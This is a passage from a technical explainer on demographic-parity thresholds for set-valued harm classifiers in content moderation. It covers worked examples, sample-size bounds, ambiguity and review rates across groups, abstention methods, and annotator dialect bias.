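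In the rule, λ is the base cutoff for including a label, and it is the same for everyone. If parity already holds, all the γ values are zero and the rule reduces to the single cutoff of Denis and Hebiri. Otherwise, γ_{k,s}/π_s raises or lowers the cutoff for label k in group s. A group whose sets contain "harmful" too rarely gets a lower cutoff for that label.

The division by π_s makes the adjustment larger in small groups. Suppose group A writes 90% of the posts and group B 10%. The two γ values for a label sum to zero, so if the cutoff rises by 0.02 in group A, it falls by 0.18 in group B. This happens because the risk weights each group by its number of posts, while parity weights the two rates equally. Adjusting mostly the small group's rate therefore adds the fewest misses overall. A minority ends up with inclusion rates close to the majority's, and the majority's cutoffs hardly change.

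### Two ways to compute them

In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, so the operator uses the classifier's scores instead and replaces the expectations with averages over a sample of items. Cohen and colleagues describe two algorithms that use these same scores.

One uses an optimiser, a general-purpose program that adjusts λ and the γ values step by step until H stops falling. H is convex, so the program cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is higher than the global one. A harm classifier with two labels and two groups has one λ and four γ values, but only three of these five numbers can vary freely because each label's γ values must cancel out.

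The other algorithm, the two-step method, needs no optimiser. The operator first pools all scores and finds the single cutoff that gives an average set size of β. Applying this cutoff to everyone gives an overall inclusion rate for each label, say 40% for "harmful". For each group and label, the operator then chooses a new cutoff, a quantile of the group's scores for that label, so that the group's inclusion rate matches the overall rate. All groups now have the same rates, and the average size is still β because the overall rates have not changed.

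Both algorithms need scores without ties. If a thousand posts all score exactly 0.35, a cutoff of 0.35 includes the label for all of them and a slightly higher cutoff includes it for none, so the inclusion rate jumps and may skip the required value. This is a real concern for platforms, since some models return rounded scores and spammers post the same text many times. Cohen and colleagues break ties by adding a tiny random number to each score, so one of two identical posts may get an extra label by chance.

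The two-step method only counts and sorts, while the optimiser repeats a calculation over the whole sample at every step. In the experiments of Cohen and colleagues, the difference in running time became large as the number of labels grew. With two labels, the difference probably matters little. The optimiser also became numerically unstable when the risk approached zero and sometimes broke the constraints. The two-step method was more robust, though it too got somewhat worse at high values of β.

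### Twenty posts worked by hand

Take ten new invented posts from each of two equally large groups, with these scores for "harmful":

- Group A: 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60, 0.90
- Group B: 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.66, 0.80, 0.95

Each of the 20 posts has a score for "harmful" and a score for "allowed", which is one minus the first, so there are 40 scores. The platform wants an average of β = 1.2 labels per post, or 24 labels in total. The single cutoff is therefore the 24th-highest score, 0.35.

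With this cutoff, one post in group A (0.60) and three in group B (0.35, 0.45 and 0.55) are ambiguous. The inclusion rates also differ, with "harmful" appearing in 20% of group A's sets and 60% of group B's, or 40% overall. The two-step method then picks the cutoff in each group that gives the overall rate. For "harmful" in group A, that cutoff is 0.20, the fourth-highest of the ten scores.

| Label | Rate in A with one cutoff | Rate in B with one cutoff | Overall rate, now used for both groups | New cutoff in A | New cutoff in B |
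|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | 20% | 60% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| allowed | 90% | 70% | 80% | 0.70 | 0.34 |

Six of the twenty posts get a different prediction set. The next table lists them, along with the post at 0.55, which stays ambiguous.

| Group | Score for "harmful" | Set with one cutoff | Set after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | allowed | both |
| A | 0.30 | allowed | both |
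| A | 0.60 | both | harmful |
| B | 0.35 | both | allowed |
| B | 0.45 | both | allowed |
| B | 0.55 | both | both |
| B | 0.66 | harmful | both |

Each group now has two ambiguous posts. The average set size is still 1.2, so four posts go to review. The equal ambiguity rates are welcome, but demographic parity did not require them.

The posts that now go to review score 0.20 and 0.30 in group A, so the classifier considers them probably acceptable, and 0.55 and 0.66 in group B. For scores between these ranges, the outcome depends on the author's group. The platform leaves the group B post at 0.45 up without review. It would remove a group A post with the same score, also without review, because 0.45 is above group A's cutoff for "harmful" and the post's score for "allowed", 0.55, is below group A's cutoff for "allowed".

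Parity also reduces accuracy somewhat. If the scores are correct probabilities, the expected share of misses rises from 11.4% with one cutoff to 13.2% after matching.

The optimiser would produce the same sets here. One solution has λ = 0.35. The cutoff for "harmful" is 0.15 below λ in group A (0.20) and 0.15 above it in group B (0.50). The cutoff for "allowed" is 0.10 above λ in group A (0.45) and 0.10 below it in group B (0.25). The sets match because no post has a score between these cutoffs and the ones in the table.

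### Why the two-step method can have a higher risk

The two-step method takes its target rates from a classifier that ignores parity, but the best rates under parity may be different. Cohen and colleagues point out that its thresholds therefore generally differ from the optimal ones, and when they do, the risk is higher.

The same twenty posts show this if the platform lowers β to 1.0. The single cutoff is then 0.55, and the overall rates are 30% for "harmful" and 70% for "allowed". To reach 30% in both groups, the two-step method labels three posts in each group "harmful". The third of these is the post at 0.66 in group B, but in group A it is the post at 0.30, which is probably acceptable.

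Suppose the platform labels both of these posts "allowed" instead. The rates become 20% and 80% in both groups, so parity still holds and the average size is still 1.0. The chance that the set contains the true label rises from 0.30 to 0.70 for the group A post and falls from 0.66 to 0.34 for the group B post. The gain of 0.40 is larger than the loss of 0.32, so the expected risk drops from 22.15% to 21.75%. The optimiser finds this exchange because it takes both groups into account when setting the rates.

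A difference of 0.4 points is small, and the two algorithms also had similar risks in the experiments of Cohen and colleagues. For a harm classifier with two labels, there is little reason to accept even a small loss, because the optimiser has to find only three numbers. The two-step method may still have an advantage because it resists numerical problems and a moderator can check it with a spreadsheet.

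### Which data each step needs

The method trains the scoring model on labelled items and chooses the cutoffs using a separate dataset. This second dataset needs only each item's score and group, because inclusion rates and set sizes do not depend on the true labels. A platform could use last week's posts, provided it knows the authors' groups.

This is convenient, but it also means that the parity and size constraints hold however bad the scores are. If a two-label model's score for "harmful" were a random number between 0 and 1, the algorithms would still produce sets with an average size of 1.2 and equal inclusion rates in every group. But the sets would contain the true label only 60% of the time, as often as if labels were chosen at random.

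Cohen and colleagues bound how far the method's risk can exceed that of the best possible fair classifier. The bound is the sum of a term that shrinks as the number of unlabelled items grows and a term that depends on the largest error in the scores. More unlabelled posts therefore bring the cutoffs closer to parity, but they cannot correct a model that misjudges a dialect. The theory also assumes that the scores take the author's group into account, which ordinary moderation models do not do. An operator can use scores that ignore the group and still get parity, but the risk may then be further above the lowest possible level.

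The two datasets must not overlap. Denis, Elie and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification*, the preprint of the multiclass work, by reusing the training data to set the fairness correction. With simulated data and a random forest, the "fair" classifier could then be less fair than the uncorrected one. A model tends to give more extreme scores to items it has already seen, so cutoffs that produce equal rates on those items produce unequal rates on new ones. A platform that buys a moderation model may not know which public comments the developer trained it on, so it should calibrate on its own recent posts.

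### How close to parity a real sample gets

The cutoffs satisfy parity almost exactly on the sample that the operator used to choose them. On new posts they satisfy it only approximately. For both algorithms, Cohen and colleagues proved that the expected unfairness is at most

C · K / √N,

where N is the number of unlabelled items and C is a constant. The same bound applies to the expected distance between the average size and β. It is distribution-free, and it halves with four times as many items. Denis and Hebiri had already shown an error of the same order, K/√N, for the size alone.

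The constant C in the theorem for the optimiser depends on each group's share of the data, although Cohen and colleagues call it universal, which suggests that only the total number of items matters. To control the inclusion rate in a group, their proof uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality to compare the distribution of scores in that group's sample with the true distribution. The error in this step shrinks with the square root of the group's sample size, so it is largest for the smallest group. The proof then replaces that sample size with its expected value, π_s times N, and absorbs the remaining factor of 1/√π_s into C. For a group that writes 1% of the posts, this factor is 10.

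In their theorem for single-label classifiers, Denis and colleagues state more explicitly that the constant depends on the number of labels and on the share of the smallest group. They also give a high-probability bound that uses the smallest group's sample size in place of N. The bound on unfairness under exact parity should therefore be read as weakening for rare groups, even though its formula contains only N.

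Suppose a platform calibrates on 40,000 posts, and one group wrote 400 of them (1%). The platform sets the cutoff so that "harmful" appears in 10% of that group's sets. The group's true rate on new posts will vary around 10% with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points. In roughly one calibration out of twenty, it will be below 7% or above 13%. For the other 39,600 posts, the standard error is only 0.15 points. Both groups would show a rate of 10% during calibration, so the platform could easily overlook the difference in precision.

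To reduce the rare group's standard error to 0.5 points, the platform needs 3,600 posts from that group, nine times as many. A random sample would need 360,000 posts to include that many, so it would be easier to collect extra posts from the rare group only. The platform must then use the group's true share of 1% wherever π_s appears, or the extra posts will distort the pooled cutoff and the average size.

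Splitting users into more groups increases unfairness, because unfairness is defined as the largest gap between groups. If 20 groups had 400 calibration posts each and a target rate of 10%, chance alone would make the highest and lowest true rates differ by about 5.6 percentage points on average. An operator who combines gender, age and ethnicity can easily reach 20 groups.

The theorems establish that the error shrinks as the sample grows, and how fast, but they are not much use for choosing a sample size. Cohen and colleagues do not give a value for C. Denis and colleagues give one for their high-probability bound, but the bound is much larger than actual errors. With two labels and 95% confidence, their margin is about 29 divided by the square root of the smallest group's sample size. For 400 posts this is more than 1, the largest value unfairness can take, and a margin of 5 points would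 require over 330,000 posts from the smallest group. The standard error is a better guide for planning.

### The experiments

Cohen and colleagues compared their classifiers with the single-cutoff method, which limits set size but ignores parity, on one synthetic dataset and one real one. They used 40% of each dataset to train the scores, 40% with the labels removed to set the cutoffs, and 20% to test the result. The scores came from gradient boosting, a common technique that combines many small decision trees.

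The synthetic dataset had 10,000 items, four equally common classes and two groups. The researchers made class and group strongly related. According to their formula, one group makes up 90% of the first class, 17% of the second, 79% of the third and 25% of the fourth. Any accurate classifier will therefore assign these classes at very different rates in the two groups.

Both kinds of classifier kept to the size limit. As β increased, the single-cutoff method became more unfair, while the parity method's unfairness stayed close to zero. The parity method reduced unfairness by as much as 0.8, which is most of the possible range, but its risk was slightly higher. These results hardly changed when true probabilities were used instead of estimated ones. The two-step method was sometimes a little less fair than the optimiser.

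Cohen and colleagues attribute the rise in unfairness to set-valued outputs' tendency to amplify bias. With one cutoff for the twenty posts, the gap between the groups' inclusion rates for "harmful" also grows, from 20 points at β = 1.0 to 40 points at β = 1.2, because both of the extra "harmful" labels go to group B. The gap cannot keep growing, because when β equals the number of labels, every set contains every label and the gap is zero. How much a larger β affects the gap depends on where each group's scores lie, so a platform would have to measure it on its own data.

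The real dataset was a survey of 1,885 people covering demographics, personality and drug use. The task was to predict how recently a person had used cannabis, in four classes from "never" to "in the past day". The two groups were people with and without a college degree. Here the parity method had about the same risk and average set size as the single-cutoff method, and its unfairness was near zero.

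This is encouraging, but the test set contained only about 377 people. If half of them had a degree, the measured gap for a label that appears in half of the sets would have a standard error of about 5 points in a single split of the data. The true gap could therefore be several points even if the measured gap is near zero. The survey also had only two broad groups, so it did not test the rare groups for which the guarantee is weakest.

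The experiments measured risk, average set size and unfairness, but did not compare the share of people in each group whose set held two or more labels. A moderation team would need that share to predict who will wait for a review. With four classes, it can differ between groups even if the average size and all the inclusion rates are the same. For example, everyone in one group could receive two labels, while half of the other group receives one label and the rest receive three.

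## Does demographic parity make ambiguous outputs equally common in every group?

Demographic parity makes ambiguous outputs equally common in every group if the harm classifier has two labels. With three or more labels, one group can receive twice as many ambiguous outputs as another, even if every label has the same inclusion rate in both groups. Cohen and colleagues don't discuss the ambiguity rate, so these are not their published results, but both follow from the definitions with a little arithmetic.

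### From inclusion rates to ambiguity rates

Inclusion rates add up to the average set size within each group, just as they do overall:

E[|Γ| | S = s] = Σ_k P(k ∈ Γ | S = s).

Demographic parity makes every term on the right the same in all groups, so the average set size is the same too. Since the overall average is β, each group's average is β. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, define equal average size as a separate fairness condition, "Equalized Set Size". Parity is stricter, because two groups' sets can have the same average size but contain different labels.

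One can also count by size. A set with three labels has at least one label, at least two and at least three, so it adds one to each of those three counts. Hence

β = P(size ≥ 1) + P(size ≥ 2) + P(size ≥ 3) + …

The first term is 1 − P(empty). Rearranging gives the ambiguity rate:

P(size ≥ 2) = β − 1 + P(empty) − [P(size ≥ 3) + P(size ≥ 4) + …].

This holds within each group. Under parity, β is the same in every group, so ambiguity rates can differ only if the groups differ in their share of empty sets or of sets with three or more labels. Empty sets raise the ambiguity rate, because other sets must then be larger to keep the average at β. Sets with three or more labels lower it, because their extra labels add to the average without making more posts ambiguous. Average size alone does not reflect either effect, although *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) interprets it as "residual ambiguity".

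### With two labels, the rates are equal

A set cannot hold three labels if there are only two, so the bracket is zero. That leaves the empty sets.

Let p be a post's score for "harmful" and 1 − p its score for "allowed". Each group has cutoffs t_h for "harmful" and t_a for "allowed". A post gets both labels if p lies between t_h and 1 − t_a, and neither if p lies between 1 − t_a and t_h. A group can have only one of these ranges, depending on whether t_h or 1 − t_a is larger. If β exceeds 1, some posts in every group must get both labels, so no post gets an empty set. Every group's ambiguity rate is then exactly β − 1.

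The other outcomes are equal as well. Without empty sets, a set that lacks "allowed" must contain only "harmful", so the share of posts labelled only "harmful" is one minus the inclusion rate of "allowed". In the earlier example with twenty posts, β was 1.2 and the inclusion rates after matching were 40% and 80%. Each group therefore had to have 20% ambiguous posts, 20% labelled only "harmful" and 60% labelled only "allowed".

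*The Coverage-Deferral Trade-Off* (Tasar, 2025) already notes that with two labels and no empty sets, the average set size is one plus the share of sets with both labels. Tasar uses "deferral gap" for the difference between groups in the share of cases sent to a person. Tasar's experiments used conformal prediction with a 90% coverage target, and fewer than 1% of the sets were empty. Under parity with β above 1, no sets are empty.

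The result requires the two scores to add up to one, which they may not do if they come from separate models. It also requires parity for both labels, but *FedCF* describes a version in which the operator can restrict the condition to "advantaged" labels. Suppose a platform applies parity only to "allowed", which appears in 80% of each group's sets, while "harmful" appears in 40% of group A's sets and 60% of group B's. If no sets are empty, 20% of group A's sets and 40% of group B's are ambiguous.

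On new posts, parity holds only approximately. As long as no set is empty, the gap in ambiguity rates is at most the sum of the gaps in the two inclusion rates. If each inclusion rate differs by 2 percentage points between groups, the ambiguity rates differ by at most 4 points. As the platform calibrates on more posts, the gaps in inclusion rates shrink, and so does the gap in ambiguity rates.

### With three labels, they may not be

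Suppose a classifier chooses between "harassment", "hate" and "allowed", and returns these sets for 100 posts from each group:

| Prediction set | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| harassment, hate | 20 | 0 |
| harassment, hate, allowed | 0 | 10 |
| only harassment | 10 | 20 |
| only hate | 10 | 20 |
| only allowed | 60 | 50 |
| **Inclusion rates** (harassment, hate, allowed) | 30%, 30%, 60% | 30%, 30%, 60% |
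| **Average size** | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| **Ambiguity rate** | 20% | 10% |

Parity holds exactly, but authors in group A receive twice as many ambiguous outputs as authors in group B. Both groups have the same number of extra labels, but group B's fall on half as many posts.

Even the best fair classifier may produce such sets. Suppose the scores for harassment, hate and allowed are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 for the posts with two labels, and 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 for those with three. For each post with one label, suppose that label scores 0.8 and the others 0.1. A single cutoff of 0.3 for all labels and both groups then produces the sets in the table. If the scores are the true probabilities, this cutoff has the lowest risk for its average set size. It also satisfies parity, so no other fair classifier with that average size can have lower risk. The optimal rule of Cohen and colleagues would therefore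 leave the gap in place.

Checking coverage would not reveal the gap either, because with these scores the set contains the true label for 82% of posts in both groups. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction* that equal coverage and equal set size generally conflict when each group has its own threshold. Even a platform that achieved both could make one group wait twice as often as the other.

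Under parity, with three labels and no empty sets, the ambiguity rate in one group can be at most twice the rate in another. With K labels, each ambiguous set holds between one and K − 1 labels beyond the first. The average number of extra labels across all sets is β − 1, so the ambiguity rate lies between (β − 1)/(K − 1) and β − 1, or 100% if that is smaller. With ten labels, the rate could be up to nine times as high in one group as in another. In the cannabis survey, which had four classes, near-perfect parity at an average size of 2 would have allowed an ambiguity rate of 33% among people with a college degree and 100% among those without, or the reverse.

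Empty sets can widen the gap further. With three labels, a single cutoff can produce both empty and ambiguous sets, which is impossible with two. If the cutoff is 0.4, a post with scores of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 gets no label, even though the classifier is almost as uncertain as it can be. A group C could have 30 posts in the set "harassment, hate", 60 labelled only "allowed" and 10 with no label. Its inclusion rates and average set size would match those of group A, whose sets stay the same at this cutoff. But group C's ambiguity rate would be 30%, and if the platform also reviews posts with no label, 40% of its posts would have to wait for review, compared with 20% in group A. Giving the ten unlabelled posts their most likely label, "harassment", would raise that label's inclusion rate to 40% and break parity.

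### Doubt that changes the action

Many platforms remove harassment and hate alike. For them, the set "harassment, hate" leaves no doubt about what to do.

If the platform reviews a post only when the labels in its set call for different actions, the order reverses and group B has more posts reviewed than group A, even though group A has the higher ambiguity rate. The platform removes 40 posts from each group. It publishes the other 60 of group A's posts, but it publishes only 50 of group B's and reviews the remaining 10, so only group B's authors wait for a review.

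This changes again if the penalties differ. A platform that suspends accounts for hate but only deletes posts for harassment needs to know which label is right, so all 20 of group A's ambiguous posts may need a reviewer. Which groups wait for a reviewer depends on the platform's policy as well as the prediction sets.

Guard models with a middle category, such as Qwen3Guard's "controversial", have the same problem. If the operator treats that category as unsafe, the action is clear for the set "controversial, unsafe" but not for "safe, controversial". If the operator treats it as safe, the reverse is true. An operator could therefore shift the waiting from one group to another by changing this setting, without changing any prediction set.

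For classifiers with more than two labels, Tasar suggests by default sending a case to a person only if its set has more than two labels. In the example, this rule happens to select group B's ten posts. But it would not send a post with the set "hate, allowed" to review, even though the platform cannot tell whether to remove it. Checking whether the labels in a set lead to different actions would be better than counting them.

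A better solution is to add the scores of labels that lead to the same action before building the sets. If harassment and hate both lead to removal, their combined score becomes the score for "remove", and the rest is the score for "publish". There are then only two labels, so under parity with β = 1.1, the action is ambiguous for exactly 10% of each group's posts. The platform can still use the original scores to tell authors which rule they broke.

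Equal review rates require reviewing some of group A's posts even though the classifier classifies all of them with high confidence, which can cause new errors.

### A separate classifier for each category

A platform that treats each harm category as a separate yes/no question can apply demographic parity to each one. Each category's ambiguity rate is then the same in every group, by the two-label result, but the share of posts that are ambiguous in at least one category may still differ between groups.

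Suppose a platform runs one classifier for hate and another for violence, both with β = 1.1. In each group, 10 of 100 posts are ambiguous for hate and 10 are ambiguous for violence. In group A, these might be the same 10 posts, perhaps threats whose target is unclear. In group B, they might be 20 different posts, 10 with reclaimed slurs and 10 about a boxing match. The platform then reviews 10% of group A's posts and 20% of group B's. With thirteen categories and an ambiguity rate of 2% in each, the share of a group's posts sent to review could range from 2% to 26%.

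A reviewer who opens a post can usually settle all its categories at once, so the author's wait depends on whether any category is in doubt, and hardly on how many. If a post clearly breaks the rule on violence and the platform will remove it anyway, uncertainty about hate doesn't delay anything. The share to compare across groups is therefore the share of posts that don't clearly break any rule but are in doubt for at least one. A platform could control this share by building one score for the final action, but not by enforcing parity within each category.

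### Setting the ambiguity rate directly

A platform that wants equal ambiguity can target it directly rather than through inclusion rates. Cresswell and colleagues recommend a similar target, "Equalized Singleton Frequency", as an alternative to equal set size. It means that the same share of sets in every group has exactly one label, which is equivalent to equal ambiguity when no sets are empty.

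A simple rule can make ambiguous outputs equally common in every group. The platform chooses an ambiguity rate ρ, say 20%. Within each group, it ranks the calibration posts by their second-highest score and finds the cutoff that the top 20% reach. A new post always gets its most likely label, and it also gets the second most likely if that label's score reaches the group's cutoff. Like the method of Cohen and colleagues, this rule requires only scores and group membership, not true labels.

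The second-highest score is the right one to rank by because adding the label with that score lowers the chance of a miss by exactly that label's probability. If the scores are correct, this rule has the lowest risk of all rules that return one or two labels and have ambiguity rate ρ in every group.

The table below compares it with the two earlier approaches on the same twenty posts. The share of misses is calculated assuming that the scores are correct probabilities.

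| Rule | Ambiguous (A, B) | Only "harmful" (A, B) | Only "allowed" (A, B) | Expected misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff for everyone | 10%, 30% | 10%, 30% | 80%, 40% | 11.4% |
| Demographic parity | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% | 60%, 60% | 13.2% |
| Equal ambiguity only | 20%, 20% | 10%, 30% | 70%, 50% | 11.65% |

Equalising only the ambiguity rate adds 0.25 percentage points of misses, while parity adds 1.8 points. Most of the extra misses under parity in this example therefore come from equalising how many posts the platform removes and publishes automatically. If only the ambiguity rate is equalised, the platform still removes three times as many posts from group B as from group A. This may be justified if group B's authors really break the platform's rules more often, but not if the scores are biased against them, and the classification rule cannot distinguish between the two cases.

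The best ranking also depends on what an ambiguous output is for. If it only sends a post to a reviewer, who can choose any label, there is no reason to limit the output to two labels. The platform should then review the posts whose highest score is lowest, because those are the posts it would most often misclassify without a reviewer. Ranking posts by their second-highest score gives the same order when there are two labels, but the order can differ when there are three. For example, a post with scores of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 has a higher second score than one with scores of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, but the latter is more likely to be misclassified because its top score is lower.

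### Methods that fix abstention by group

Work on classifiers that abstain deals with almost the same problem, since with two labels, returning both is the same as declining to decide. A single threshold for abstaining can widen gaps between groups, as *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) also warns, so some methods set a separate threshold for each group.

In *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, Schreuder and Chzhen let the operator fix the abstention rate for each group. Every group must have the same share of positive decisions among the cases the classifier decides. Under these conditions, the method minimises the error rate among decided cases. The best rule abstains when the score falls within a band whose position and width depend on the group, and decides "yes" above the band and "no" below it.

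If the operator chooses the same abstention rate ρ for every group, this is the problem Cohen and colleagues solve with two labels and β = 1 + ρ. Parity for sets makes the share of ambiguous outputs ρ in each group and equalises the share of posts labelled only "harmful". The objectives also match, because the number of decided posts is fixed, so minimising errors among them minimises misses overall. Neither paper states this equivalence, but it follows from their definitions. A platform that only needs to choose between "harmful" and "allowed" could therefore have used the 2021 method, which also allows different review rates for different groups. Schreuder and Chzhen suggest that an operator might want more human decisions for a disadvantaged group. The main contribution of the newer method is that it handles more than two labels, although parity no longer guarantees equal ambiguity in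 that case.

Schreuder and Chzhen's guarantees show that review rates are easier to control than parity. With two groups and 95% confidence, a platform needs about 2,400 unlabelled posts from a group to keep that group's review rate within 5 percentage points of its target. Guaranteeing the same margin for parity at a 10% review rate takes about 360,000 posts from each group. Both figures are cautious because actual errors are usually smaller than the bounds. The theory allows the operator to sample each group separately, so Schreuder and Chzhen recommend collecting the same number of posts from every group.

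They tested the method on about 48,000 census records, predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000, and on 1,000 credit applications. The groups were men and women, and the abstention rate ranged from 1% to 20%. On the census data, the method satisfied parity and matched or exceeded the original classifier's accuracy with moderate abstention. On the credit data, abstaining in 1% of cases preserved accuracy, though results varied more because the dataset was small. In one test on the census data, a random forest produced many tied scores and the abstention rates missed their targets. Adding random noise of at most 0.001 to the scores fixed this.

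These accuracy figures exclude the cases sent to human reviewers. Schreuder and Chzhen assume that they will handle those cases accurately and fairly, and warn practitioners not to overlook this assumption.

*Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2025) offers a more general framework for more than two labels. It adjusts an existing classifier to meet any set of conditions expressed as averages over cases, such as parity and a limit on abstention. The paper also outlines an extension to prediction sets, in which the classifier gives each label a probability of being in the set. These probabilities can control the average set size and how often each label is included, but not how often the set is ambiguous. For example, if two labels each have a 50% chance of inclusion, the classifier might always return exactly one of them, which is never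 ambiguous, or it might return both half the time and neither the other half.

Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan's main framework could still handle ambiguity if every possible set of labels were treated as a separate answer, though they do not work out this case. With three labels there are eight such sets, including the empty one. The share of group A's posts that receive two or more labels is then an average over posts, like the other conditions. A platform could require both parity and equal ambiguity, and a solution always exists, since it could at worst assign sets at random with the same probabilities in every group. The framework's classifiers may also randomise, so two identical posts could receive different answers, although the chosen settings make this rare.

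Other methods take the reviewer into account. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, choose the classifier and the cases for human review together. Their fairness conditions apply to the final decisions, including those made by people, because a fair classifier and a fair reviewer can still produce unfair results together. The method requires data on reviewers' past decisions, which a platform with a moderation team may have. It can limit the total share of cases sent to people, but one group could still account for most of those cases. The same mathematics would allow a separate limit for each group, though they do not list this condition.

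*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that looks for subgroups the classifier seems to treat unfairly and compares each person in them with similar people from other groups. If a prediction looks unfair but the classifier is confident, a human reviews it and sees the reason for the suspicion. If the prediction looks unfair and the classifier is uncertain, the method reverses it. On a moderation platform, a reversal could publish, without human review, a post that the classifier would have removed. The method does not try to equalise review rates, so a group that the classifier treats badly may get more reviews, and those reviews may help the group.

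Equal rates for broad groups can also hide differences within them. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticises existing abstention methods because they burden small subgroups and usually check fairness only between coarse groups. If a platform reviews 10% of posts by women and 10% of posts by men, it may still review 30% of posts by older women who write in a minority dialect. The direct rule can use finer groups, but its cutoffs become less precise as the groups get smaller.

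## Which errors does equal ambiguity cause, and in which group?

Suppose that 2% of group A's posts and 12% of group B's break a platform's rules. The harm classifier is nearly perfect, scoring those posts around 0.99 for "harmful" and the rest around 0.01. With two labels, demographic parity and β = 1.1, the platform has to review 10% of each group's posts. It also has to automatically remove the same share of posts in both groups, and it makes the fewest mistakes if that share is 2%.

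| Out of 100 posts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| removed automatically | 2 harmful | 2 harmful |
| sent to a reviewer | 10 innocent | 10 harmful |
| published automatically | 88 innocent | 88 innocent |

Every set contains the true label, so there are no misses, but all the reviewed posts are innocent in group A and harmful in group B. In group A, 10 of 98 innocent posts (10.2%) wait for review, while the platform removes both harmful posts at once. In group B, no innocent posts wait, but 10 of the 12 harmful ones do. If posts stay visible while they wait, people who read group B's posts see more harmful content. If the platform hides them, innocent authors in group A lose part of their audience.

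### How large a difference parity can absorb

Let a be the share of posts that the platform removes automatically, which parity makes equal in all groups. Within each group, the platform removes the posts with the highest scores for "harmful" until it reaches a, reviews the next β − 1 and publishes the rest. Let h be the group's share of harmful posts. With nearly perfect scores, the group has no misses if

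a ≤ h ≤ a + (β − 1).

If h is smaller than a, the platform runs out of harmful posts to remove and removes innocent ones. If h is larger than a + (β − 1), it publishes some harmful posts. A single value of a can therefore avoid both errors in every group only if the highest and lowest harmful shares differ by at most β − 1. In the example they differ by 10 percentage points, which is exactly β − 1, so only a = 2% works.

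The gap between groups in how often the predicted outcome occurs is often larger than the share of cases a platform can review. *The Coverage-Deferral Trade-Off* lists these rates for six common test datasets, none of them about moderation. The gap is 1.2 percentage points between bank customers under and over 40, but 19.8 points between men and women when the outcome is a high income. On the income data, even a perfect classifier would have to refer at least 19.8% of cases to a person to satisfy parity without misses.

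If the platform in the example can review only 5% of posts (β = 1.05), some misses are unavoidable. For any a between 2% and 7%, the platform removes a − 2% of group A's posts although they are innocent, and publishes 7% − a of group B's posts although they are harmful. These two rates always add up to 5%, but they apply to groups of different sizes. The total number of misses is therefore lowest when they all fall on the smaller group:

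- If group B is smaller, the best choice is a = 2%. The platform then publishes 5 of group B's 12 harmful posts and makes no mistakes in group A.
- If group A is smaller, the best choice is a = 7%. The platform then removes 5 of group A's 98 innocent posts and makes no mistakes in group B.

Cohen and colleagues' formula has this effect because it divides the parity adjustment by the group's share of posts. If group B writes 10% of the posts, the best cutoff for "harmful" is about 0.01 in group A and 0.99 in group B. The platform would then publish some of group B's posts with a predicted probability of harm of about 99%. A moderation team would probably refuse to publish them, but removing them would break parity.

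The choice of group also depends on treating all misses as equally bad. Suppose group B writes 30% of the posts and the platform considers a missed harm three times as bad as a wrongful removal. The platform would then prefer a = 7%, which would move the misses to innocent authors in the larger group and raise the share of all posts with a wrong automatic decision from 1.5% to 3.5%.

All these misses result from equal removal rates. The simple rule that equalises only the ambiguity rate would review 5% of each group's posts and decide the rest correctly, so it would miss no harmful posts. But group A has too few harmful posts to fill its five reviews, so at least three of the reviewed posts would still be innocent.

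### Can the platform trust the harmful shares?

So far we have assumed that the 2% and 12% are the true rates. A real platform knows only what its annotators label as harmful, or what models trained on those labels classify as harmful. If the labels are biased against group B, part of the difference between the two rates is measurement error, which is the main argument for parity.

There is good evidence of such bias. According to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English or its author identified as African American. Differences in what people wrote could explain part of this, but annotators were also significantly less likely to call the same tweet offensive when the researchers told them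 its likely dialect. In later work, Sap and colleagues found that annotators who held more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

Language models used in place of human annotators show a similar bias. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, wrote 20 confrontational messages in Standard American English and converted them to African American Vernacular English without changing their content. On average, 19 models called the African American Vernacular English versions toxic 9.1 percentage points more often, and 18 of the 19 showed a difference in that direction. Since every message was confrontational, the difference in ordinary traffic may be much smaller. Dialect also seems to matter more than an explicit cue such as a name, since replacing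 a typically White name with a typically Black one in short biographies raised the share of "aggressive" ratings by only 1.2 percentage points.

The direction of the bias varies. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared annotators who belonged to the group a text was about with annotators who did not. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings to content targeting Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ratings to content targeting Asian people. The measured share of harmful content therefore depends on who supplied the labels. The result does not show how annotators treat authors from these groups, because the comparison grouped texts by whom they targeted.

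Suppose now that both groups actually break the rules in 2% of their posts, but biased labels mark 12% of group B's posts as harmful. A classifier that reproduces these labels nearly perfectly leads to the same decisions as in the first table, but 10 of the 12 group B posts labelled harmful are innocent. Without parity, the platform could remove all 12. With parity and β = 1.1, it removes two and sends ten to a reviewer, who can correct labelling mistakes. If the scores don't separate the wrongly labelled posts from the others, the expected number of innocent posts removed automatically falls from 10 to about 1.7. The review helps only if the reviewer is less biased than the annotators.

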